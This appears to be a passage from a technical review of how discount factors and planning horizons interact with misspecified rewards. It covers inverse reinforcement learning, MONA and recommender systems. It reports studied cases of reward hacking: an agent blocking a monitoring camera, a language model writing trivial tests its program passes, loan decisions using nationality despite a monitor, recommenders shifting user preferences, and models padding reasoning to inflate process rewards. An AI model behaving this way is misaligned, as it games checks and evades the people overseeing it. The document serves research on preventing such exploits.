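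#### Shaping that preserves the old horizon

A designer might try to avoid this by choosing a better potential. The most helpful one is the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent can then judge each action by its immediate shaped reward. In a deterministic environment, the best action in every state has a shaped reward of 0, and any worse action has a negative one.

But "best" here means best at γ₁. An agent with any other discount factor also gets 0 on every step if it follows the policy that is best at γ₁, and less if it departs from it, so it makes the same choices as the agent the designer made the shaping for.

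In the earlier example, an agent faces the same choice every 1,001 steps and can take a shortcut that gives a reward of 1 immediately and −1,000 at the end of the cycle. The best policy at γ = 0.99 takes the shortcut, while an average-reward agent refuses it. If the reward is then shaped using the values at γ = 0.99, taking the shortcut gives a shaped reward of 0 on every step, and refusing it gives about −0.96 once per cycle. The average-reward agent therefore takes the shortcut too, and its true reward averages −0.998 per step.

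The leftover term, −(1 − γ₁)Φ(s′), accounts for the change. States shortly before the harm have a potential of about −1,000, so the term adds about 10 to the agent's reward at each step there. Over the whole cycle, it adds almost exactly 1,000, which cancels the penalty. An engineer who switched to average reward to make the agent more far-sighted would see no improvement.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour with the wrong discount factor

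A designer can try to infer a reward function from what people do instead of writing one, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm needs a model of how a person's rewards lead to their actions. The model might be that the person always acts optimally, or that they usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. Both models require a discount factor, and studies of how people discount the future give a wide range of estimates.

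Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any error in this discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. The result holds in any environment where the choice of action affects what happens next, for any model in which potential-based shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. All the standard models meet this condition.

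The proof uses the shaping leftover. If the agent can influence how often it enters some state, give that state a potential of X and every other state a potential of 0. At γ₁, this leaves behaviour unchanged, so nobody can find out X by watching. At γ₂, it changes a policy's score by

X × n × (γ₁ − γ₂) − pX,

where n is the discounted number of times the policy enters the state and p is the probability of starting there. (The published proof has a plus sign before pX, but the term is the same for every policy, so the argument is unaffected.) Policies that enter the state more often gain or lose more. Since X can be as large as one likes, this term can outweigh all the other rewards.

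#### An example with two routes

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a small example of how this happens. A person can go straight to a destination or stop at an intermediate state on the way. Suppose the person usually goes straight there, and that their discount factor is 0.95 but the algorithm assumes 0.96 (both numbers are invented). Three reward functions could explain the person's behaviour.

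| Reward function | Going straight | First leg of the detour | Second leg | Detour's value at γ = 0.95 | Detour's value at γ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 192 | −200 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −190 | 200 | 0 | 2 |

An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.96 can't distinguish A from B, because they predict the same behaviour at that value. If it returns B and an engineer trains an agent with it at the person's discount factor, 0.95, the agent takes the detour. Using the learned reward at 0.96 isn't safe either. The person's true reward function could be A or C, which lead to the same behaviour at 0.95 but favour different routes at 0.96. The algorithm receives the same actions in both cases, so it can't return the right answer for both.

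The first of these problems can occur even when the assumptions about the person are correct. If the person's discount factor really were 0.96, the algorithm still couldn't distinguish A from B, and B would still be wrong for an agent trained at 0.95. Skalse and Abate note that no standard model guarantees that a learned reward function will work at a new discount factor, even if every assumption about the demonstrations was correct.

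#### A distance between reward functions

The 2023 theorem has a strict requirement that the optimal policies be exactly the same. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a reward function with similar optimal policies. To study this, they needed to measure how different two reward functions are. Comparing the rewards directly doesn't work, because multiplying a reward function by 100 changes the rewards but not the ranking of policies, while a very small reward function and its negative have almost the same rewards but opposite rankings.

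Their 2024 paper uses a distance called STARC, which they had developed with other researchers. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. For each reward function, consider all the versions that differ from it only by potential-based shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Choose the version with the smallest sum of squared rewards.
2. Multiply each result by a positive number so that its squares add up to 1. (A reward function that scores all policies equally stays at 0.)
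3. Take half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

The STARC distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It is 0.5 between any ordinary reward function and one that gives every policy the same score. Two reward functions at right angles are about 0.71 apart, although Skalse and Abate give a figure of about 0.5. A small distance limits the true reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward function, measured as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies.

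The distance depends on the discount factor because the first step uses shaping. In the example, the distance between reward functions A and B is 0 at γ = 0.96 and 1 at γ = 0.95.

Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no algorithm can guarantee a distance below 0.5, whichever discount factor the comparison uses. Because the assumed factor differs from the person's, the comparison factor must differ from at least one of them. If it differs from the person's, two opposite reward functions can produce the same behaviour. A reward function that consists only of shaping for the person's discount factor makes the person indifferent between all policies, and so does its negative. At the comparison factor, the shaping no longer cancels out, so the two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders and are 1 apart. The algorithm gets the same behaviour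 as input in both cases, so the reward function it returns must be at least 0.5 from one of them. If the comparison factor differs from the assumed one, the algorithm has no way to choose between two opposite reward functions built in the same way from shaping for the assumed factor.

#### How much this matters in practice

The theorem describes the worst case over all reward functions, and the ones that cause problems can have very large values. In the two-route example, reversing a preference of 1 requires a potential above 100 when the discount factors differ by 0.01, and above 1,000 when they differ by 0.001. A designer who could rule out rewards of that size would have some protection. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of reward functions may avoid the negative result. For instance, the proof fails if the reward function can reward only a single transition, because no two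 such functions differ by shaping. But the designer must be sure that the set includes the true reward function.

A correct discount factor may not exist. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that a large body of behavioural research suggests people discount hyperbolically. This means they are more impatient over short delays than over long ones, a pattern no single γ can reproduce. The paper also describes 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. This suggests that it is still worth getting γ approximately right, although an approximate value comes with no guarantee.

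Some other mistakes are harmless. In a model where people choose better actions more often, an error in how strongly they favour those actions doesn't change how the inferred reward function ranks policies. An error in the discount factor is more troublesome because the discount factor determines which reward functions can't be told apart by observing behaviour.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

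Most designers write reward functions by hand and adjust them until the agent behaves well. The natural reward for a task, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, often gives an agent too little to learn from, so experts use more detailed rewards instead. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that these rewards can be overfitted, meaning they work with the setup the designer tested but less well with others. They found this again in a controlled study of experts designing rewards under conditions meant to resemble the experts' usual work.

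The corridor shows how a reward function could be overfitted to a discount factor. Suppose an engineer trains at γ = 0.9 and the agent keeps falling into the pit before it finds the goal. The engineer adds a reward of 0.3 for every step to encourage it to stay alive. The agent now avoids the pit long enough to find the goal, and going straight there is still the best policy, since wandering is better only when the per-step reward exceeds 0.56. If a colleague later raises γ to 0.99, that threshold falls to 0.051 and the best policy is never to finish, which tests at γ = 0.9 would not have revealed.

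Booth and colleagues also found that experts typically set rewards by judging how good each action was in each state, one at a time. They call this strategy myopic. The resulting rewards describe the task incorrectly because the algorithm adds them up.

In effect, the experts were giving the kind of approval that Shah and Ngo discussed, but to an agent that adds up future scores. Suppose a designer gives a score of 2 for each step towards the goal, including the last, and 1 for waiting. An agent with γ = 0 always moves forward. But in the last square before the goal, finishing gives 2 and waiting forever gives 1/(1 − γ), so any agent with γ above 0.5 gets a higher total by never finishing.

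Ngo's formula corrects these ratings by subtracting γ times the best rating available in the next state. At γ = 0.9, an ordinary step forward is then worth 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, waiting is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the final step is still worth 2 because nothing follows it. The agent now goes straight to the goal. If γ changes, the subtraction has to be recalculated. When the rewards computed for γ = 0.9 are used at γ = 0, moving forward still ranks above waiting. At γ = 0.99, the agent can collect 0.2 for each ordinary step forward, and whether it finishes depends on the rating for stepping back. If that rating is 1.9, stepping back is worth 0.1 after the original subtraction, and an agent that moves back and forth forever collects about 15, compared with 2 for finishing.

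## Experiments that vary the horizon

Few researchers have given agents a wrong reward, changed how far ahead the agents look, and measured the true reward they earn. The largest experiment of this kind found that the discount factor has only a weak effect. Experiments on tasks built to contain a multi-step exploit found a much stronger effect.

### Random errors in random environments

Karwowski and colleagues studied how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's informal law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their environments included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff the agent could slip off, branching trees, and environments with up to 512 states and random transition probabilities.

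In each environment they drew two random reward functions. They treated one as the true reward and mixed in more and more of the other to make ten proxies:

proxy = (1 − t) × true reward + t × other reward.

For each proxy they computed a series of policies, from nearly random to fully optimal. They rescaled true scores so that the worst possible policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. The normalised drop height is the highest true score in the series minus the true score at full optimisation. For example, if the true score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.6, the drop is 0.2. (The published formula has the opposite sign, but the results treat a drop as positive.)

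The true score dropped in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 runs. The other runs weren't necessarily harmless, because an agent whose true score climbs steadily to 0.6 and stops there has a drop of 0, even though the best policy would have scored 1.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops geometrically. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Optimisation starts by moving in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Stronger optimisation leads to more turns and so more chances of a drop.

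#### Changing only the discount factor

The main experiment used discount factors of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, but it varied many other settings at the same time. Karwowski and colleagues therefore ran separate tests on random environments with 8 to 64 states, changing one setting in each. For the discount factor, they drew γ uniformly between 0 and 1. The line that best fits the results is

drop = 0.0033 + 0.0070 × γ.

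The predicted drop is about 0.003 at γ = 0 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99. It triples, but even the larger figure is only 1 per cent of the range between the worst and best policies. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the correlation is only 0.07, so γ accounts for about half a per cent of the variation in drops. (The published R² of 0.01 is rounded up.)

| Setting that varied | Correlation with the drop |
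|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 |
| Sparsity of the rewards | −0.09 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.07 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Number of states | −0.01 (not significant) |

The angle measures how differently the two reward functions rank policies. It was much more strongly related to the drop than γ was, which supports the view that the choice of criterion is secondary.

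But the experiment could not detect some ways a long horizon might matter. Karwowski and colleagues rescaled the true scores separately at each γ, which removes any difference between horizons in how much total reward an agent can lose. Suppose the best and worst policies differ by 0.1 reward per step forever. Choosing the worst one loses 1 in discounted reward at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.999, but after rescaling both losses equal 1. They also scored each agent using its own discount factor, so a short-sighted agent was not penalized for ignoring later rewards that a designer might care about.

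Most of the horizons were also very short. With γ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, 90% of agents have an effective horizon of less than 10 steps, and only 1% have one of more than 100. Random transitions probably weaken the effect further. If most actions can lead almost anywhere, an agent's position soon stops depending on its earlier choices, and an agent with a long horizon has few long plans to find.

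#### Stopping early instead

Karwowski and colleagues also proposed a remedy that does not change the horizon. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, optimisation should stop once the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in the occupancy measure falls below a threshold proportional to sin θ. Beyond that point, further optimisation would reduce the return under some possible true reward function within that angle of the proxy.

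In the experiments, this rule prevented every drop in true reward. It also gave up 10 to 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any of the possible true rewards would fall.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a version of the approval training that Shah had defended in 2020. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, a MONA agent maximises only

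immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the exploit needs at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then taking advantage of the gap in monitoring. It isn't meant to prevent a single bad action from receiving a high reward.

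#### The theorem on control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues state the method's main advantage as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if arrows lead from its action, through that variable, to something that counts towards its objective.

For an ordinary agent, such paths run through every later state and reward, whereas for a MONA agent they run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing from preparing an exploit that will yield reward later. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making an action look more useful to a human rater than it is.

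The theorem describes incentives and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A MONA agent could still set up an exploit by accident, or because of habits from earlier training.

Two further theorems concern performance when the approval equals the reward that an expert policy would go on to collect after the action. The MONA agent then earns at least as much as the expert, and if the expert is optimal, so is the agent. But both results measure performance by the reward function the agent is given. If that function is wrong and the "expert" is the policy that best exploits it, the second theorem guarantees that the agent will exploit it just as well. The protection comes from forecasting reward on the assumption that a well-behaved policy will choose the later actions.

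#### Two tasks for a language model

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Both training methods gave the same rewards at each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced what the model learned to do in the first, so the experiments compared a horizon of two steps with a horizon of one.

In the coding task, the model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but had no instructions to check that they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

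Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. Ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the training reward but lower on good-quality tests that the model had never seen. When the task was to sort a list of numbers, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list.

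In the other task, with five seeds, ordinary training led the model to base loan decisions on applicants' nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this, while MONA did not.

The coding task was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues instructed it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They believe this subtly affected exploration and learning.

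In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the method's developers, Filan raised another difficulty. If the first step rewards only correctness, a trivial test earns as much as a demanding one, so nothing stops a short-sighted model from writing trivial tests. Lindner replied that the grader probably also scored more thorough tests somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this made the grader a reasonable stand-in for a human who can't fully judge the tests but finds ten identical ones odd. The team had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone.

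This exchange shows how much the first step's reward matters when the horizon is short. MONA removed the later advantage of writing easy tests, so the grader's preferences and the model's existing habits determined which tests the model wrote.

### Lengthening the horizon one step at a time

The third experiment varied the horizon over a much wider range. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants it to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can push a box in front of the camera and then get both boxes into the hole undetected.

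The proxy reward is 1 for each box, while the true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for any later one. Each step also carries a penalty of 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The exploit always has the higher total proxy reward, because the second box adds 1 and the penalty for the extra steps can't exceed 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues computed policies with planning horizons of 1 to 50 steps. Each horizon is a hard cutoff, unlike a discount factor. As the approval, they used each state's value under a policy that pushes in only one box. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval because it doesn't help that policy.

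With a horizon of one step, the agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to exploit the camera, first from starting positions where the exploit needed few steps and eventually from every starting position. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a longer horizon can make a harmless reward error harmful.

The error here is a false reward that the agent can collect only once per episode, some steps after it starts preparing. Like the late bonus in the earlier example, this reward comes too late to affect an agent with a short horizon. But if the second box were already at the edge of the hole and the camera were blocked, even an agent that looked one step ahead could collect the proxy's extra point, unless the approval discouraged it.

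#### Imperfect approval

The overseer in this experiment knew the right answer, so Farquhar and colleagues also added random noise to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, because it had to make up for the overseer's mistakes by planning further ahead, but too long a horizon still led to the exploit. Lindner told Filan that a range of about 5 to 15 steps still gave good behaviour. More noise narrowed this range by raising its lower end.

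Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it avoided the exploit better than an agent with very noisy approval did. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. A designer who didn't know how many steps an exploit needed would have to guess the safe limit on the horizon.

Random noise is a mild test. Lindner thought systematic mistakes would probably be a bigger problem, especially if the overseer tended to reward steps that happened to prepare an exploit.

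Another version, which used a neural network trained with PPO, gave similar results. Farquhar and colleagues also started one such agent from a policy that always exploited the camera. MONA training removed the behaviour, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the exploit.

#### When a longer horizon helps

Lengthening the horizon doesn't always change performance in the same direction. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths of three steps each. The table uses Lindner's illustrative rewards, which match the paper's totals.

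| Path | Reward on each step | Total over 1 step | Total over 2 steps | Total over 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

Agents that look one or three steps ahead take the upper path, which is the better one. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and loses 91. The one-step agent chooses the better path only because its first reward happens to favor it.

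Because such cases exist, the developers could not prove that a shorter horizon rules out any class of exploits. Lindner said they found no assumptions they were happy with that would give a strong guarantee. They would have to assume that plans that are very bad in the long run rarely look good in the short run.

### What short-sighted training leaves unsolved

The protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a simulation in which a fixed copy of the model completed the task from the current step, and they used the resulting score as the approval. The model was still trained to optimize only one step ahead, but nationality again affected the loan decisions.

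Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval. In the most cautious, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help them do so. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, or asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. A still less restrictive overseer simulates the outcome. The least restrictive overseer waits for the real outcome and calculates the approval from it, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to fall and proxy reward to rise as the overseer becomes less restrictive, but they leave measuring how quickly to later work.

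Exploits that need only one step also remain possible. In the coding task, the model could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are usually easier to notice, provided each step is small enough for the overseer to judge. For a very capable agent, a safe step might have to be very short.

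MONA may also reduce performance, as Ngo's point about AlphaGo suggests. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that turned out to be brilliant. It looked like a mistake to experts at first, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits they thought developers could usually detect and correct.

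Farquhar and colleagues chose their three tasks to contain a multi-step exploit, so the results don't show how common such exploits are. In a fourth task, which they left out of the main results, the agents didn't learn one. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and agents with a long horizon could have earned more by agreeing to take turns winning at a very low price. They sometimes tried this during training but then went back to competing, as the MONA agents did. The researchers think problems with the training setup were the most likely reason the collusion didn't last.

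#### A partial replication

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original team's released results to confirm the published figures for the camera task. The PPO agent with ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath did not independently repeat the training, but did rerun the simpler version that computes policies directly.

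The new part of the study replaced perfect approval with a learned forecast. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to the exploit. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. Heath tried horizons of one and four steps.

None of the agents with learned approval returned to frequent exploitation. The best one, with a horizon of one step, never exploited the camera but did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to exploit the reward. The result does not show whether learned approval would stay safe in an agent competent enough to do so.

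### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses what to show people, and companies often judge it by engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. A short-sighted system tries to match what a user wants now, while a far-sighted one can also increase engagement by changing what the user wants, if some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a short-sighted recommender system with a long-horizon one in a simulation, training both with PPO. They made users' choices more predictable when their preferences lay in certain regions, so a system could raise engagement by shifting their preferences into those regions.

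They then gave each system three scores, for how well the content matched users' current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They treated the sum of the scores as a better measure of real value than any one score. Finally, they repeated the training with a reward that weighted all three scores equally.

| Score | Short horizon, current preferences only | Long horizon, current preferences only | Short horizon, all three scores | Long horizon, all three scores |
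|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Match with original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Match with preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

(Some sums differ slightly from their columns because of rounding.)

When the reward included only current preferences, the long horizon raised engagement by 31 per cent and lowered the sum by 35 per cent. When the reward included all three scores, the long horizon raised the sum by 24 per cent. Both results come from the same simulated environment, so whether a longer horizon helped or harmed depended on how well the reward was specified. None of the other experiments tests this interaction so directly.

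The second half of the result is less surprising than the first, because the researchers trained those systems on the same sum they used to judge them. The result also depends on the choice of scores, since someone who welcomed a change in a user's tastes wouldn't want to penalise it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measures would sometimes penalise harmless changes. They also built the simulation so that a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to change preferences, though real settings may not allow this. The short-sighted system also changed preferences, but less strongly.

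#### Hidden long horizons

Setting γ to 0 doesn't always produce a short-sighted system. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) created the test that Carlsmith later discussed, where an agent can give up reward now to benefit its future self. They found that both Q-learning and population-based training could cause nominally short-sighted agents to do this.

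This method trains several agents side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of agents from the best 20 per cent, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Suppose each agent learns only from its immediate reward, but the method compares them every ten steps. The selection then has a longer horizon than the agents do, because an agent that happens to give up immediate reward for later reward can earn more by the tenth step and be copied.

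Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training caused users' interests to change earlier, faster and further. It also changed the mix of users more at the same level of performance. Because the simulation was designed to let recommendations influence users, the experiment shows how the training method strengthened that effect, but not how large it would be on a real site.

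The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that no agent benefits from its own earlier actions. It worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

Ordinary retraining can have the same effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers a recommender that always picks the item with the best predicted effect on a long-term measure. The paper shows that if the company repeatedly deploys this recommender and retrains it on the results, under mild assumptions the recommender approaches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

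Suppose an exploit needs three steps. In the first round, the system learns from its data that the last step is rewarded. After retraining, its predictions reflect that it now takes that step, so the step before it also looks valuable. Another round adds the first step. The system never plans more than one action, but the long-term measure passes information about later rewards back to earlier choices. The paper suggests treating the longest horizon in the measure as the system's effective horizon. It also notes that real recommenders are more complicated, and that researchers have yet to study how far this complexity limits their influence on users.

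The same process could undermine MONA if developers repeatedly retrained the overseer's forecasts on the outcomes of the agent's behaviour. The overseer's approval would come to depend on those outcomes, and the agent could gradually learn the exploits that MONA was meant to prevent.

#### When the immediate reward is the faulty proxy

A recommender's horizon can also be too short. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats clicks and ratings as imperfect proxies for long-term results, such as how often people come back. A system that maximises the immediate response may reduce later visits.

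Learning directly over the whole period requires far more data, so the paper proposes learning within single sessions and adding a bonus at the end of each session. The bonus estimates how the session will affect the user's later behaviour. Like MONA, this method combines a short horizon with a forecast of what comes later. But the forecast comes from records of what users did, so the method lacks MONA's protection if the long-term measure is wrong.

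### No direct test of average reward

None of these studies trains an average-reward agent and a discounted agent on the same wrong reward. Only Karwowski and colleagues varied γ across its range, and they used discounted sums throughout. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on the camera task changed the number of steps the agent looked ahead but not γ.

The camera task shows why such a comparison would need care. Suppose, using invented step counts, that the intended route puts one box in the hole on step 6. The exploit puts the first box in on step 11 and the second on step 16, and then the episode ends. The table gives the proxy score of each route, without any approval. "With restarts" means that the agent starts again after each episode and counts the rewards from later attempts.

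| Criterion | Intended route | Exploit | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, one attempt | 0.54 | 0.47 | intended route |
| γ = 0.95, one attempt | 0.72 | 0.95 | exploit |
| Total reward, one attempt | 0.94 | 1.84 | exploit |
| γ = 0.95, with restarts | 2.72 | 1.70 | intended route |
| Long-run average, with restarts | 0.157 | 0.115 | intended route |

A discounted agent with a single attempt chooses the exploit at any γ above about 0.916. An average-reward agent, which needs restarts in any task that ends, chooses the intended route because it could finish the task more than twice in the time the exploit takes. A discounted agent with γ = 0.95 also chooses the intended route once it has restarts, so this comparison doesn't show that the average criterion is safer than discounting.

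Researchers who compared standard episodic training with average-reward training could therefore mistake an effect of the restarts for an effect of the criterion. To avoid this, they would need to give both agents the same restarts and judge both by the same measure of true reward.

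## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers usually treat this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds a token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The reward is typically 0 until the last step, when the model receives a single number, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Engineers commonly set γ to 1 because every episode is finite.

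The usual criterion is the undiscounted total reward over an episode, including in papers from company laboratories. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer's return as the sum of its token rewards. *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes training on automatically checked outcomes as the standard approach for reasoning. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for accuracy and correct formatting, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). This evidence comes from published research and openly released models, so it doesn't establish which criterion OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use for their newest systems.

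Without discounting, a right answer earns 1 whether it takes 50 tokens or 50,000. A wrong answer that a faulty checker accepts also earns 1, even if the model spent 10,000 tokens working towards it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per token, that false reward would be worth practically nothing, but so would the reward for a real solution of the same length.

### Tokens, turns and tool calls

A language model working as an agent alternates between writing and using tools, for example to run a program and read the output. Engineers may then count a whole turn or tool call as one step, which changes how fast a given discount factor shrinks later rewards. If a turn contains 500 tokens, a discount factor of 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9999 per token.

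*Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics chips and improve them over several turns, with each turn's program scored separately. It compared two ways of crediting a turn: the discounted sum of the scores from that turn onwards, and the largest discounted score among them. Suppose the programs in one three-turn series score 1, 1, 1 and those in another score 0, 0, 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the sum credits the first turn with 2.44 in the first series and 1.28 in the second, while the maximum credits it with 1 and 1.28. In this example, the sum favours several decent programs over one very good one, and the maximum does the reverse.

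In the experiments, the discounted sum with γ = 0.4 did worse than the alternatives on the first turn but improved the most over eight turns. Its effective horizon is less than two turns, which would be far too short if each step were a token, but here each step is a complete attempt at the program.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

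The original version of GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu and colleagues showed that this biases training. Suppose a group has two right answers, each with an advantage of 1, and two wrong ones, each with an advantage of −1. The table uses invented answer lengths to show how strongly training pushes each token up or down. The last column shows the push with a fixed divisor of 1,000 tokens instead of the answer's length.

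| Answer | Advantage | Push per token, divided by own length | Push per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Dividing by an answer's own length makes training favour short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones. For a single update, this has the same effect as replacing the reward with the advantage divided by the length, which ranks a long wrong answer above a short one even though the engineer's reward function gives both 0. The difference arises because GRPO subtracts the group average before dividing. This makes a wrong answer's value negative, and dividing by a greater length brings it closer to 0. Dividing the original reward of 0 by any length would still give 0.

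Liu and colleagues trained a small model on maths questions with GRPO and with a corrected version that drops the division by answer length. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing even when the reward was improving more slowly. The corrected version prevented this and made wrong answers on the test questions much shorter. Researchers had often taken the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign of better reasoning. Some of that growth may instead come from the division by length, but answers also grew under the corrected version, which suggests that the division isn't the only cause.

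Liu and colleagues found the same error in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, which divided by answer length although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length. The software therefore optimised something other than the written objective, as did the policy-gradient code that Nota and Thomas found was missing a discount factor. The version of GRPO that Han and colleagues use divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token in a long answer counts as much as one in a short answer.

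The corrected version also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If one of eight answers to a question is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 if four are right, so the harder question gets about one and a half times as much weight.

### Scores for each step of reasoning

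A single reward at the end of an answer gives the model little information about where it went wrong. Some researchers therefore use a process reward model, a separate neural network that scores each step of the reasoning. Adding up these scores creates a new risk, because the model can earn an inflated score many times in one answer.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stop Summation* by changing how they combined the scores. The usual method adds up the scores of the current and later steps, while theirs uses the lowest of those scores and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. Suppose the network gives 0.8 to any sensible-looking remark about how to approach a problem. Three such remarks have a sum of 2.4 and ten have a sum of 8, but the minimum is 0.8 in both cases, so adding more remarks no longer raises the combined score.

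With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to write high-scoring thoughts about the problem without solving it. By step 80 its average on five maths tests had fallen to around 30 per cent, below the 39.5 per cent it scored before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3 per cent.

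Training with the minimum failed later, at around step 270, when the model learned to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." The process reward model scored such a step highly because it couldn't detect that no solution would follow. The model could exploit the sum by collecting a score repeatedly, but it needed only one false score to exploit the minimum. Checking the final answers of about a tenth of the training problems kept training stable with the minimum but not with the sum.

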